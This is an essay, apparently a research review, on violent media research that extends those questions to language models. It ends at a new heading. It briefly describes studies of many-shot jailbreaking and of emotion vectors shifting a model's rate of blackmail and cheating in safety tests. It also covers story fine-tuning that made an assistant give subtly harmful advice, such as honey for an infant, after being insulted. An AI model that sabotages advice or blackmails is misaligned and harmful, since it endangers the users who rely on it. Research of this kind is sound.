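In one study, 84 people played a modified version of the shooting game *Unreal Tournament 3* for 12 minutes. Half fired a grenade launcher and saw gory deaths, and the other half fired tennis balls from a toy gun. Everyone then played 25 rounds of the noise-blast task, with volume and length settings from 1 to 10.

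| Score from the same players | p-value | Apparent effect of the violent game |
|---|---|---|
| Number of loud blasts (8 to 10) | Below 0.001 | More aggression |
| Average volume after losing a round | 0.045 | More aggression |
| Average volume | 0.074 | None |
| Average length | 0.334 | None |
| Volume in the first round | 0.779 | None |
| Number of quiet blasts (1 to 3) | 0.002 | Less aggression |

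The violent game led to more loud blasts and more quiet ones, which mostly cancelled out in the average. Suppose one player chooses a loudness of 5 in all 25 rounds, while another chooses 9 ten times, 1 ten times and 5 five times. Both average 5, but only the second player chose any loud or quiet blasts.

The result for loud blasts remains significant after correcting for 13 tests, so chance doesn't explain it very well. The violent game may have made these players' choices more extreme in both directions, but the General Aggression Model predicts only louder blasts. A researcher who reported only the loud blasts would have presented the result as clear support for the theory. In the largest of the three experiments, with 214 people, none of the 13 scores showed a significant effect.

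Participants also respond to the noise they receive. In the largest experiment, the imaginary opponent's setting in the previous round explained on average 39% of the variation in the volume a player chose and 32% of the variation in length. Much of the measured behavior is therefore retaliation, and studies that program the opponent differently are hard to compare. Partly for this reason, some researchers score only the first round, before the opponent has done anything.

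*The competitive reaction time task* (2019) defends the task's flexibility as a way to test a wide range of hypotheses. A researcher studying unprovoked aggression does need a different score from one studying revenge. *Analytic flexibility in laboratory aggression paradigms* (2019) cites a count of more than 150 scoring methods but finds that the choice of method made only a slight difference to how aggression scores relate to personality traits. This suggests the scores have much in common, but even a slight difference between them could matter in media research, where the whole effect may be no larger.

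*Toward a More Valid Assessment of Behavioral Aggression*, by Lobbestael, Emmerling and colleagues, offers free software and a scoring method derived from data that would remove much of this choice. The procedure still varies between recent studies. In a 2025 experiment with young children, *Aggressive motivation mediates the influence of prosocial video game play*, only the opponent sets the noise during the first 25 rounds. In a 2026 study of how people interpret hostility, *The Independent and Combined Roles of Attentional and Interpretative Biases*, participants choose both volume and length before every round. Both papers describe the task as valid, but neither tests violent games, so they show only that the measure is still in regular use.

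Researchers have similar freedom with surveys. In *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour*, Przybylski and Weinstein (2019) describe several papers based on one survey of children in Singapore. One paper measured violent gaming by combining three questions: how often players help each other, how often the child shoots or kills other players, and how often characters try to hurt each other's feelings. A later paper used four questions, two of them new, and split them into separate scores for violent and non-violent content.

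### Null results from tests planned in advance

Preregistration removes most of these choices because researchers commit to their measures and analysis beforehand. Przybylski and Weinstein preregistered a study of 1,004 British teenagers aged 14 and 15. The teenagers named the games they had recently played, and the researchers used official European and American ratings to measure how violent those games were. A parent or other carer reported how aggressively each teenager had behaved in the past month. Teenagers who played more violent games were not more aggressive, and the researchers found no sign of a tipping point beyond which aggression rose.

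Using separate sources for gaming and aggression is an improvement over asking one person about both. However, with 1,004 people, the margin of error for a correlation is about ±0.06, so the study is good evidence against a correlation of 0.20 but hardly any against one of 0.05.

Another problem with experiments is that violent games often differ from peaceful ones in more than violence. They can be more competitive or more frustrating, and either could make a player angry. Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Null effects of game violence, game difficulty, and 2D:4D digit ratio*, dealt with this by modifying a single shooting game to be violent or less violent, and hard or easy. They assigned 275 male students to the four versions and chose one measure of aggression. Neither violence nor difficulty made a difference.

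Defenders of the effect can reasonably answer, as Greitemeyer does, that some studies will miss a small effect. If the true correlation is 0.08, about three in four experiments with 140 participants would find nothing significant. But if the effect is that small, the older small experiments should also have produced many more null results than journals published.

A null result can also provide almost no evidence, because a non-significant p-value doesn't show whether the data support "no effect" or are simply too weak to tell. In *How Much Evidence Is p > .05?*, Hilgard, Engelhardt and colleagues (2017) examined experiments that had reported no effect of violent games and found that the strength of the evidence varied. They recommend larger samples, games built for the experiment, and Bayesian analysis, which compares how well "no effect" and "some effect" each predict the data.

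### Longer exposure

Parents and legislators mostly worry about years of play, but the experiments are very short. Kühn and colleagues calculated that participants in the experiments covered by two major meta-analyses played for a median of 15 minutes and a maximum of two hours, and that most experiments measured the outcome immediately afterwards. Bushman and co-authors described one paper as "a long-term experimental study". In a blog post, the statistician Gelman (2018) objects that the experiment lasted three days and that participants played again on each day, so it still measured immediate effects.

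Kühn and colleagues ran a much longer experiment with adults who had rarely or never played video games in the previous six months. They randomly assigned 90 people to play the violent *Grand Theft Auto V*, the life simulation game *The Sims 3*, or nothing. The 25 people who completed the violent condition played for an average of about 35 hours over eight weeks. The researchers tested everyone before the eight weeks, at least a day after the last session, and two months later.

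Kühn and colleagues measured 52 outcomes, including aggression, empathy, sexist attitudes and impulsiveness. Comparing the violent game with the two other conditions at two later times required 52 × 4 = 208 statistical tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about ten would be significant by chance. After correcting for this, they found no significant changes, and they describe the result as strong evidence against harmful effects in adults.

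The study is strong evidence against large effects. With about 25 people in each group, a comparison of a single score has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, whereas a correlation of 0.10 corresponds to a difference of only 0.2. Measuring people beforehand makes the test more sensitive, but correcting for 208 tests makes it less sensitive. The participants were also adults aged 18 to 45 without psychological problems, and were probably not the people most likely to be affected.

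Johannes and colleagues (2022) studied a far larger sample of 2,580 people who played the online shooters *Apex Legends* or *Outriders*. Game companies supplied the actual playing times, so the study didn't rely on players' memories. Over six weeks, time spent playing had practically no relation to how angry people later felt. The study measured anger rather than aggression, and because its participants already played shooters by choice, it cannot show what happens when someone starts. But it weakens the idea that each session leaves behind a little anger that builds up over time.

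### Following young players over time

The meta-analysis by Prescott and colleagues, which found a coefficient of about 0.08 after full adjustment, was the best evidence for a long-term effect. Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020) reexamined the question in *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play*, using a preregistered analysis. They added newer studies and some that Prescott and colleagues had missed. They report that several effects in the earlier analysis were larger than in the original papers, but allow that Prescott and colleagues may have obtained figures that they themselves could not reproduce.

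Across 28 samples with about 21,000 young people, the average effect was 0.059, with a confidence interval of 0.034 to 0.084. If this is read as a correlation, about 52 of 100 heavy players of violent games would score above the median for aggression, compared with 48 of 100 light players. There was no sign of publication bias this time, but effects varied with how researchers conducted and reported their studies.

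| Feature of the study | Effect with it | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised measure of aggression | 0.026 | 0.113 |
| Clinically validated measure | −0.005 | 0.070 |
| Independent ratings of game violence | 0.028 | 0.079 |
| Cites at least one contrary finding | 0.032 | 0.114 |

Drummond and colleagues gave studies one point for each of six good practices, including preregistration and the first three in the table. The ten samples with at least three points had an average effect of 0.012, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Drummond and colleagues interpret the larger effects in papers that cite no contrary work as a sign that researchers who expect an effect tend to find one.

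These differences could have other explanations. Doctors use clinically validated questionnaires to identify children with serious problems, so these may miss a slight rise in pushing and name-calling. Older papers had fewer null results to cite, and older studies also found larger effects. The three-point cut-off was exploratory, so preregistration did not protect it from the flexibility that Drummond and colleagues criticise in others. Only two of the 28 samples came from preregistered studies, and Ferguson wrote or co-wrote both. Studies that adjusted for more background characteristics did not find smaller effects, which fits poorly with Ferguson's catalyst model, where family and temperament explain the link.

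The quality differences do offer a good explanation for the ethnic differences that Prescott and colleagues found. Most studies of Latino participants came from Laredo, Texas, and used a well-validated checklist of children's behaviour, so the near-zero effect there may reflect the checklist rather than the children.

Drummond and colleagues found slightly smaller effects in studies with longer gaps between measurements, and they argue that this contradicts theories that the effects accumulate. But the trend was so slight that they prefer to say the gap makes little difference. The test is also indirect, because many children change what they play over several years, which would weaken the link between early gaming and later aggression even if each hour of violent play added to aggression. Still, these studies provide no evidence that the effects accumulate.

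### Retractions

Journals have also retracted some papers in the field because nobody could verify their data. In 2017, *Communication Research* retracted a study by Jodi Whitaker and Bushman, which had reported that people who played a violent shooting game with a pistol-shaped controller were better at shooting a mannequin in the head. Two critics, Patrick Markey and Malte Elson, had noticed irregularities in the data, and the original records were no longer available to check. That year, *Gifted Child Quarterly* also retracted a paper Bushman co-wrote on violent cartoons and children's verbal skills, after Hilgard questioned the results. Hilgard later reported implausible statistics in a series of papers from a research group in China, and journals retracted at least two of them.

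These retractions have little direct effect on the estimates above, because the papers all appeared after the 2010 meta-analysis and neither marksmanship nor verbal skill is a measure of aggression. They matter more as evidence about how errors are caught. In each case, an outside researcher found the problem after peer review by examining data or reported statistics that many papers in the field did not make available.

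### The American Psychological Association's statements

In a 2005 resolution, the American Psychological Association linked violent games to aggression. When it began to review that position, a group of scholars urged it to be more careful. Their *Letter to APA on policy statement on violent media* (2013) objects to drawing conclusions about public health and violent crime from laboratory measures that may only loosely resemble them. It also points out that youth violence had fallen to 40-year lows while games spread. The scholars were right not to credit games with the decline, because many things affect crime rates. For the same reason, the decline does not rule out the possibility that games slightly increase violence.

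The association's 2015 resolution nevertheless called the link between violent games and aggressive behaviour "one of the most studied and best established". Two years later, its media psychology division advised politicians and journalists to stop connecting violent games with serious aggression. Washington State Magazine's *The evidence that video game violence leads to real world aggression* notes that the division was addressing serious aggression, while the resolution covered aggressive behaviour in general.

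In 2020, the association revised its resolution to make this distinction explicit. It kept the claim of a small, reliable association with outcomes such as yelling and pushing, but said the evidence was insufficient to establish a causal link to violence. Around the same time, Ferguson and colleagues re-examined the meta-analysis behind the 2015 resolution. They had difficulty reproducing it because it included some studies without relevant data and left out many available ones. Their own analysis found negligible effects on aggressive behaviour, small ones on aggressive thoughts and feelings, and larger ones on desensitisation. They also thought weak methods and researchers' expectations had inflated the effect estimates, especially in experiments.

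### How small an effect matters

Maya Mathur and Tyler VanderWeele argued in 2019 that the rival meta-analyses disagree less than their authors think. Meta-analysts usually report an average and whether it is significant, but the true effect probably differs between groups of people and kinds of games. If these true effects follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation τ, the share of them above a threshold q is

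1 − Φ((q − μ) / τ)

where Φ is the area under a standard bell curve up to that point. Mathur and VanderWeele found that, in each of the main meta-analyses, violent games increase aggression in the great majority of settings but almost always by very little.

In the later figures from Drummond and colleagues, the 17 samples with a standardised measure of aggression had a mean true effect (μ) of 0.026 and a standard deviation of true effects (τ) of 0.026. About 84% of true effects would then be above zero, but fewer than 1% above 0.10. In the 11 samples without such a measure, μ was 0.113 and τ was 0.038, which puts over 99% above zero and 63% above 0.10. Supporters and critics can therefore agree that effects are mostly positive but disagree about whether any of them matter, depending on which group of studies they trust.

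Drummond and Sauer, in *Divergent meta-analyses do not present uniform evidence that violent video game content*, object that this treats all the meta-analyses as equally sound. If weak methods push every estimate slightly upwards, the meta-analyses may agree on small positive effects only because they share that bias. Mathur replied that the paper claimed only to show that the published results conflict less than people believe, not to resolve these methodological problems. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *More Common Ground Than Conflict in Video Game Data*, researchers also have not agreed on how large an effect must be to matter in practice.

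Drummond and colleagues set their threshold at 0.10 in advance and admit that it is debatable. One reviewer suggested about 0.04, and another about 0.2. In Scientific American, Ferguson dismisses the adjusted effect of 0.08 from Prescott and colleagues as essentially meaningless because it explains less than 1% of the variation in aggression. He gets that figure by squaring the effect, which Funder and Ozer warn against. Drummond and colleagues do the same when they describe the step from 0.078 to 0.059 as a 43% drop in explained variance, although the effect itself fell by only 24%. Their better argument is that an effect this small could come entirely from flaws in the studies. Funder and Ozer take small effects seriously only if researchers have estimated them reliably.

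Supporters reply, much as cultivation researchers do, that a tiny average effect matters when millions of people are exposed. But multiplying the estimated effect by the size of the audience also multiplies any bias in the estimate.

Researchers also disagree about how much to adjust for. In 2015, Ferguson combined 101 studies of children and adolescents and found a correlation of 0.06 between video games and aggression. He used mostly partial effects, which measure the link that remains after adjusting for other characteristics. *The Limited Informativeness of Meta-Analyses of Media Effects* (2015) calls this choice unjustified on methodological and theoretical grounds. Adjusting for sex is clearly necessary, because boys play violent games more and fight more, but adjusting for temperament could hide part of a real effect.

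More meta-analyses of the existing studies are unlikely to settle the dispute. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.05 would need about 3,100 participants, more than ten times as many as in the 2019 experiment by Hilgard and colleagues. The researchers would have to use versions of one game that differ only in violence, and wait at least a day after play before measuring aggression, so that priming has worn off. They would also have to specify a single aggression score and the smallest effect they care about before seeing any data, and publish the data afterwards. People who test language models can choose among scenarios and scoring rules as freely as psychologists can choose among aggression scores, but they can run thousands of trials far more cheaply than psychologists can recruit 3,100 players.

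## Priming, arousal and desensitisation: what a model can and cannot share

In the General Aggression Model, priming and arousal take effect within minutes of a violent scene, while desensitisation develops more slowly. A language model has no physiological arousal, but it does process stories in its prompts, so other parts of this account might apply to it.

### Priming and the context window

A model's context window holds the text it can use to produce the next token, including its instructions, the conversation and anything the user has pasted in. A story placed there changes the probabilities of what follows but doesn't change the model's parameters. This resembles priming more than the effect of years of viewing, but priming in people fades with time, while the model can use the story's exact words until they drop out of the context window.

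A story primes a model in the way it might prime a person only if it affects the model's response to something unrelated. A man who has just watched a brutal film, for example, may take a bump from a stranger in the lobby as an attack, although the film had nothing to do with the stranger. A model that continues a dark opening with more darkness doesn't meet this condition, because it is only predicting text well. Nor does a model that acts on a story because it was prompted to, since it is following instructions.

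Großmann, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Stories*, gave stories to agents running on Llama 3.1 70B before a public goods game. In each of five rounds, every agent received 10 tokens and chose how many (t) to put into a shared pool. The game multiplied the pool by 1.5 and divided it equally among the N agents, so an agent's payoff was

π = 10 − t + 1.5 × (sum of all contributions) / N

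With four agents, each token returns only 0.375 to the agent who gives it, so an agent earns the most in any single round by keeping everything. But all four get 15 each if they all give everything, compared with 10 each if they all keep everything. The table averages the results for two nonsense stories and for eight stories about cooperation.

| What the agents received | Share of tokens given, same story for all | Same, with one player who never gives | Tokens earned in groups with mixed stories |
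|---|---|---|---|
| No story | 0.55 | 0.49 | 73.8 |
| Instruction to maximise own reward | 0.48 | 0.50 | 90.9 |
| Nonsense stories | 0.69 | 0.60 | 69.5 |
| Cooperation stories | 0.86 | 0.61 | 66.1 |

Cooperation stories raised giving by 0.31 compared with no story, but nonsense stories raised it by 0.14, so nearly half of the increase did not depend on a message about teamwork. When one player never gave anything, the advantage of cooperation stories over nonsense almost disappeared. The agents apparently responded more to what happened in the game than to the story's moral.

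In mixed groups, agents given cooperation stories earned the least. Großmann and colleagues describe this as a reversal of the effect, but the stories probably still made these agents give more. Everyone in a group gets the same share of the pool, so the agents who earn less are the ones who gave more.

The experiment is weak evidence for priming because the prompt told each agent, "Your behavior is influenced by the following bedtime story". An agent that behaved like the characters was doing roughly what the prompt described. Großmann and colleagues do not interpret the results as human-like priming, and they note that the cooperation stories contain many words about teamwork.

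### A questionnaire after a trauma story

Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, gave GPT-4 a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure how anxious a person feels at the moment. It has 20 statements, such as "I am tense", each scored from 1 to 4, so totals run from 20 to 80. Without a story, GPT-4 scored 30.8, which would count as low anxiety in a person. After first-person accounts of traumatic experiences, each about 300 words long, it averaged 67.8, with scores ranging from 61.6 for a road accident to 77.2 for a military story. A neutral text about two-chamber parliaments led to lower scores than any of the trauma stories. When a relaxation exercise followed a trauma story, the average fell to 44.4.

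The researchers use "anxiety" as a metaphor for these answers. GPT-4 may simply have answered as the narrator. Before every item, it received a first-person account of terror, and the item was also in the first person. The instructions were to report its "current state", but a model could still take this to mean the narrator's. The control text, about parliaments, has no frightened narrator, so comparing the two can't rule this out. A third-person account of the same events would have been a better control.

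The experiment also measured only questionnaire answers. Ben-Zion and colleagues cite earlier work in which anxiety-inducing prompts made models' answers more biased, but did not test whether their own trauma stories had this effect.

### When the task itself is a story

In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) changed the story around a task without changing the decisions it involved. Their agents investigated a disease outbreak, a computer fault or a diamond theft by reading documents, talking to characters, running tests and moving between places. Across 1,890 sessions with three models, the agents talked most in the disease story, read most in the computer story and ran the most tests in the crime story. The choice of story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in these actions as the personality descriptions the researchers assigned, such as "methodical"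 or "hands-on".

In two of the three models, agents that talked more in the disease story were less successful, as were agents that tested more in the crime story. This makes it less likely that these habits were sensible adaptations to each task.

Wang and colleagues attribute the habits to pretraining text, where medical cases involve consultations and detectives collect forensic evidence. They predicted that a fourth story, set in a kitchen, would lead to more talking than the average of the other three, and it did (21% of actions against 18%). But they did not vary or examine the training text. The ratio of 5 to 31 also depends on the stories and personalities they chose. Three similar crime stories and ten extreme personalities would probably have given a much lower figure.

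This result is closer to Huesmann's scripts than to priming by an unrelated film, because a familiar kind of story evokes a familiar sequence of actions. It also suggests that a model could learn a script from its training text, which a prompt then activates.

In a stricter test of priming, a model would correct the spelling in a brutal story and then, in the same conversation, explain why a stranger bumped into somebody in a lobby. If its explanations were more hostile than after an equally tense story without violence, the result would be a fair counterpart to the human effect. The test should use current models, since the models in the three experiments above date from 2023 to 2025.

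### Do story patterns grow stronger in long conversations?

In *The Storyteller in the Model*, Rigby, Saremi and colleagues (2026) suggest that models absorb roles such as the hero, the villain and the underdog, along with the arc from tension to resolution. They argue that replies drift towards these patterns as a conversation gets longer. For example, an assistant might introduce a complication into a user's problem because stories usually have one.

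The paper, published in July 2026, reviews other research and contains no experiment. Its most direct evidence for escalation is a 2024 study of "many-shot jailbreaking" by Anil and colleagues. They found that models became more likely to produce forbidden behaviour as the number of examples of it in the prompt grew, following a power law. However, the prompts already contained the behaviour the models copied, so story arcs from pretraining aren't needed to explain the result. Rigby and colleagues also cite findings that fine-tuning on insecure code can lead to harmful answers on unrelated subjects. These findings show that the effects of training can spread, but they come from code rather than stories.

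Rigby and colleagues call their work a "hypothesis paper" and acknowledge that none of the studies they reviewed isolates the mechanism. In their abstract, however, they go further and say the evidence is consistent with an influence that intensifies over longer exchanges. They propose a good test, fine-tuning one model on classic story arcs and another on neutral text of the same length, then comparing them on unrelated tasks. They also propose measuring whether heroes and villains become more prominent over conversations of 20 or more turns. That could show drift but not its cause, since some conversations become long because the user and the model are at odds.

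Models seem to have internal components for storytelling. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (Liu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) identified such components in three small open models. Switching some of them off in two of the models made the generated text less story-like. The components were more active when a model was writing a story than when it was writing an explanation, which is some evidence that story patterns do not govern everything a model writes.

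### Emotion without a body

Arousal outlasts its cause, so someone still worked up by a story can mistake that arousal for anger at a stranger. For the same thing to happen in a model, exciting text would have to produce an internal state that persists after the text ends and influences the model's response to something unrelated.

There is good evidence that emotion-like states affect a model's behaviour. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who feel one of 171 emotions. They used the model's internal activity on these stories to calculate a direction, or "emotion vector", for each emotion. The vectors differed mainly in how pleasant and how intense the emotion is, and these two dimensions correlated with human ratings of pleasure and arousal at 0.81 and 0.66 respectively.

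The researchers then added emotion vectors to the model's activity while it compared pairs of tasks. Adding the "blissful" vector to a task raised its preference score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. Task scores ranged from roughly 600 to 2,500. Emotion vectors also affected how often the model used blackmail or cheated on tasks in safety tests.

Prediction training gives a reason to expect representations like these, since a desperate character acts differently from a calm one, but no similar reason to expect lingering arousal in the model itself. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming text, and they found no persistent emotional state of the Assistant. The model can still use earlier emotional passages. When a user described an anniversary party, the "happy" vector was weaker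 just before the reply if the user had first said the marriage had been going badly than if they had said it had been going well. The earlier sentence was relevant here, so the difference reflects correct use of context rather than misplaced arousal.

Emotion in a prompt doesn't simply pass to the Assistant either. Across eight prompts, the emotion vectors at the end of the user's message had a correlation of only 0.11 with those at the start of the reply. The researchers chose these prompts because a suitable reply would differ in tone from the message, so the result shows that the model can keep the emotion in the message separate from the emotion in its reply, but not that it always does.

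An exciting story with no hostility in it would provide a better test. Researchers could put an account of a thrilling football final in the prompt, follow it with an unrelated insult from a user, and compare the replies with those after a dull match report. If the model has an analogue of arousal, its replies should be more hostile after the thrilling account, and suppressing the intensity dimension inside the model should remove the effect.

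### Why repetition need not dull a model

Desensitisation depends on habituation, in which a person reacts less and less to a repeated stimulus. Of the mechanisms in the General Aggression Model, desensitisation is probably the least likely to apply to language models.

Suppose a model trains on thousands of stories in which someone finds a body and screams. To predict the scream, the model has to represent the character's horror in the last story as much as in the first. If it stopped representing the horror, its predictions would get worse, and training would correct this.

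Repetition does reduce how much the model learns from a scene. Training raises the score of the correct token by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave that token. If the model gave "screamed" a probability of 1%, this factor is 0.99, and at 99% it is 0.01. A familiar scene therefore hardly changes the model, but the model still predicts the scream almost perfectly.

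A model could nevertheless come to look desensitised. If the characters in its training text step over bodies without comment, it will learn to write characters who do the same, and this might affect how the Assistant behaves. The weaker safety behaviour in many-shot jailbreaking can also look like desensitisation. Both are better explained as imitation, because they depend on how the characters or the assistant in the text respond rather than on how often the model has encountered violence.

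To find a true analogue of desensitisation, researchers would have to train models on text with different amounts of violence while keeping the characters equally horrified by it. They would then give each model a new violent passage, measure the emotion vectors, and check how readily the Assistant helps a victim. A weaker response in the model trained on more violence would be evidence of desensitisation. No published study seems to have done this.

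### Stories that reach the model through its users

Fiction about AI can also affect a model's replies through its users, even when the fiction is not in the training text or the prompt. People who have seen many films about treacherous machines may expect a chatbot to be treacherous, write to it more suspiciously, and get colder answers as a result. Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* makes this argument based on an experiment from the MIT Media Lab.

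In the experiment reported in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023) told users that a mental health chatbot was caring, was manipulative or had no motives. Half of each group talked to a chatbot using GPT-3 and the other half to a version of ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s. According to MIT News, 88% of those told the chatbot was caring believed it, compared with 79% of those told it had no motives and 44% of those told it was manipulative.

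Pataranutaporn told Scientific American that users who thought the chatbot was caring became more positive towards it, and the chatbot became more positive in return. When users expected manipulation, they and the chatbot each became more negative in response to the other. The pattern did not appear with ELIZA, which suggests that it depends on a model that adapts its tone to the user's.

This supports the later steps of the argument, from expectations to prompts and from prompts to replies. It doesn't test the first step, because the users heard a short description of the chatbot, not a story. More than half of them rejected the negative description, so a film about an imaginary robot might not do much to change what people expect from a real chatbot. Dozens of such films seen since childhood might do more.

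The effect can also weaken at every step of such a chain. Suppose films affect expectations with a standardised effect of 0.2, expectations affect the tone of prompts with an effect of 0.3, and tone affects the replies with an effect of 0.5. If these effects are linear and there is no other route, the total effect is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03. The spiral that Pataranutaporn describes could increase this total over a long conversation. Removing stories about hostile AI from the training data would not block this route, because users would still have seen the films.

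## Learning from characters: imitation and resemblance

A model that seems desensitised to violence may only be imitating the characters in its training text. People also pick up behaviour by watching others, without practising it or being rewarded for it themselves, which psychologists call observational learning. Research suggests that people copy some characters more readily than others, and a recent experiment found something similar in language models.

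### Bandura and the Bobo doll

The psychologist Albert Bandura divided observational learning into four processes. An observer has to pay attention to the behaviour, remember it, be able to reproduce it, and have a motive for doing so. Motivation separates learning from performance: without a motive, someone who has learned from a film how to pick a lock may never pick one.

*Transmission of Aggression Through Imitation of Aggressive Models* (Bandura, Ross and Ross, 1961) reports the experiment that made the idea famous. The researchers studied 72 nursery school children. A third watched an adult punch, kick and hammer a large inflatable clown called a Bobo doll, another third watched an adult play quietly, and the rest saw no adult. The researchers then annoyed each child slightly by taking away some attractive toys, and led the child to a room with a Bobo doll. Children who had seen the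 attack repeated many of the adult's specific moves and phrases, although the adult was no longer there.

Boys copied a man's physical attacks about twice as often as a woman's. Girls copied a woman's aggressive remarks more often than a man's, but they didn't copy her physical attacks more often than his. Each of these subgroups had only six children, and Bandura and colleagues reported just "some confirmation" that children prefer to copy their own sex.

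Later experiments used films. According to a course reading from the online learning company Alison, children copied a cartoon character less than a live adult, but the cartoon weakened their restraint just as much. In 1965, Bandura varied what happened to the attacker at the end of a film. Children who saw the attacker punished copied less than those who saw the attacker rewarded. But the difference disappeared when Bandura offered them treats for every move they could reproduce, so the children who had copied less had still learned the attack.

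It isn't clear how much this reveals about violence. Anderson and Bushman's definition of aggression requires a target that wants to avoid harm, so hitting a Bobo doll, a toy made to be hit, doesn't count. Children in a strange room may also take an adult's behaviour as a demonstration of how to use the toy. The researchers observed the children within minutes of their seeing the adult, so the experiments show that children can learn an attack by watching it, but not that they will later use it on a classmate. According to a reference entry from EBSCO, a research database company, researchers are still interested in whether the behaviour generalises to other situations.

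### Identification and a field study from Brazil

Bandura and colleagues related their results to identification, a psychoanalytic term for how a child takes on a parent's behavior. Media researchers use the word more loosely to mean sharing a character's point of view or wanting to be like them. They usually claim that viewers are more likely to copy characters who resemble them, have high status or get rewarded. Huesmann and colleagues followed American children for about 15 years and found that those who had identified with aggressive television characters of their own sex were more aggressive as adults. But aggressive children may simply see more of themselves in aggressive characters.

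*Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) partly avoids this problem because viewers didn't choose when the programmes arrived. It examined the evening serials (*novelas*) of the Brazilian television network Globo. Most of the younger leading women in them had no children, at a time when large families were common in Brazil. Globo's signal reached different parts of the country in different years, so the researchers could compare births in areas that had it with births in areas that didn't yet.

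Where Globo was available, women were about 5% less likely to give birth in a given year. The effect was strongest among poorer women and women in the middle and later childbearing years, which suggests that women stopped having children sooner rather than starting later.

La Ferrara and colleagues found no sign that the result arose because Globo expanded first into places where families were already shrinking. Parents in areas with Globo were more likely to give their children the names of *novela* characters, and fertility fell more among women close in age to the leading female characters. Both findings are evidence against other explanations, such as television lowering fertility by filling the evenings. The second is also what one would expect if people copy characters like themselves. It is still hard to tell whether women imitated the characters directly or came to see small families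 as normal because their neighbours were watching too.

### Human characters who changed the Assistant

A language model has no sex or age, but some story characters resemble the Assistant more than others. In *Story Imprinting*, Cocola, McKinney, Mayne and colleagues (2026) tested whether such characters influence the model, even when they are human.

The researchers had a model write a dialogue between two people, then add narration to turn it into a short story. In each training example, a user asks for a story and the Assistant replies with the whole text. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 or Kimi-K2.6, an open Chinese model, on thousands of these examples, then tested the Assistant in ordinary conversations unrelated to stories.

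In one experiment, GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 stories in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of the stories (1.7%), the person asking suddenly insults the helper, who stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. Another model then played a user asking the Assistant about matters that had not come up in the stories, such as insulin doses and mortgage payments. The Assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user turned rude and in none where the user stayed polite. A version trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice after an insult in 0.9% of conversations.

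Part of the 16% may have a different cause, because an Assistant that drops a safety warning after an insult may just be giving in to an annoyed user. Cocola and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test in which the insult was unrelated to the advice. In one version, the user mentions an eight-month-old son, insults the Assistant's writing style, and asks whether to flavor the boy's oatmeal with banana or with honey, which can give infants botulism.

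On this test, GPT-4.1 hardly ever recommended the unsafe option after training on 100 sabotage stories. After training on 2,000, a third of the total, it did so in 8% to 64% of cases, depending on the question. The effect is therefore real, but for GPT-4.1 the claim that 100 stories are enough depends on the looser test. Kimi-K2.6 did recommend the unsafe option in 3% to 22% of cases after 100 sabotage stories, but a version trained only on harmless stories also did so in 13% of cases on one of the four questions.

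Another experiment used stories in which the helpers never say what they like. When somebody asks about a spreadsheet, a helper's fingers might stop mid-keystroke, but the helper then gives friendly, correct advice. Two models screened the stories and removed any whose narration named a preference. After training, Kimi-K2.6 had to choose between helping with a spreadsheet and giving emotional support. The table shows how often it picked the analytical task for this choice and for one that never appeared in the stories.

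| Training stories | Spreadsheets over emotional support | Logic puzzles over comforting books and films |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 38% |
| Neutral helpers | 43% | 36% |
| Helpers who seem to like spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Helpers who seem to dislike spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

A liking for spreadsheets carried over to logic puzzles, but a dislike barely did. Word matching doesn't explain the shift well, because no character states a preference and the Assistant showed its preference through its choices. Training on stories can also have side effects. When the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1, the neutral stories alone made the model considerably less likely to choose spreadsheets.

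### Which characters have the most influence

To compare the influence of different characters, Cocola and colleagues gave each type a harmless quirk and checked which quirk the Assistant picked up. The helper was friendly and useful in 4,000 stories and dismissive in another 4,000. In half the stories of each kind, the other person forbade something, such as the use of a particular tool, and the helper then started mentioning bees if it was friendly or crows if it was dismissive. A second dataset swapped the animals in case one was easier to learn.

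When a user told the finished Assistant not to do something, it adopted the friendly helper's animal in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive helper's in about 10%. Cocola and colleagues call this the affinity effect. It also appeared when the rival helper was sarcastic or secretly harmful. It was smallest when the rival was a polite person who asked for help instead of giving it (about 30% against 20%). The researchers got the same pattern without animals, using characters who switched to pirate speech or Shakespearean English.

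The Assistant had learned both quirks, however. The researchers showed this with system prompts, which are instructions that a developer places before a conversation. When told to be dismissive, the model mostly produced the dismissive helper's animal, and a prompt to be sarcastic had a similar effect for the sarcastic helper. Prompts to act as a saboteur or as an equal had weaker effects and mostly just suppressed the friendly helper's quirk.

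Models also seem to imitate a character more as they resemble it more closely. One set of stories included a helper who was sarcastic, used numbered lists and ended every reply in French. As the researchers added these features to the system prompt one at a time, the model generally showed this character's quirk more often and the ordinary helper's quirk less often.

The affinity effect doesn't require a model already trained to be an Assistant. Cocola and colleagues trained a base model directly on the stories, then used sample dialogues to set up a persona. A helpful persona learned more from the helpful characters. A surly persona, Fred, learned more from the dismissive and sarcastic characters, but still learned more from the helpful character than from an equal or someone asking for help. This may be because Fred, like the helper, answers questions.

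When the researchers mixed the stories with text resembling ordinary pretraining data, the effect in the base model was much weaker. This result is probably a better guide to ordinary pretraining than the 50% and 10% figures, because any one type of character makes up a tiny share of real training text.

### Does the Assistant resemble a Yale graduate?

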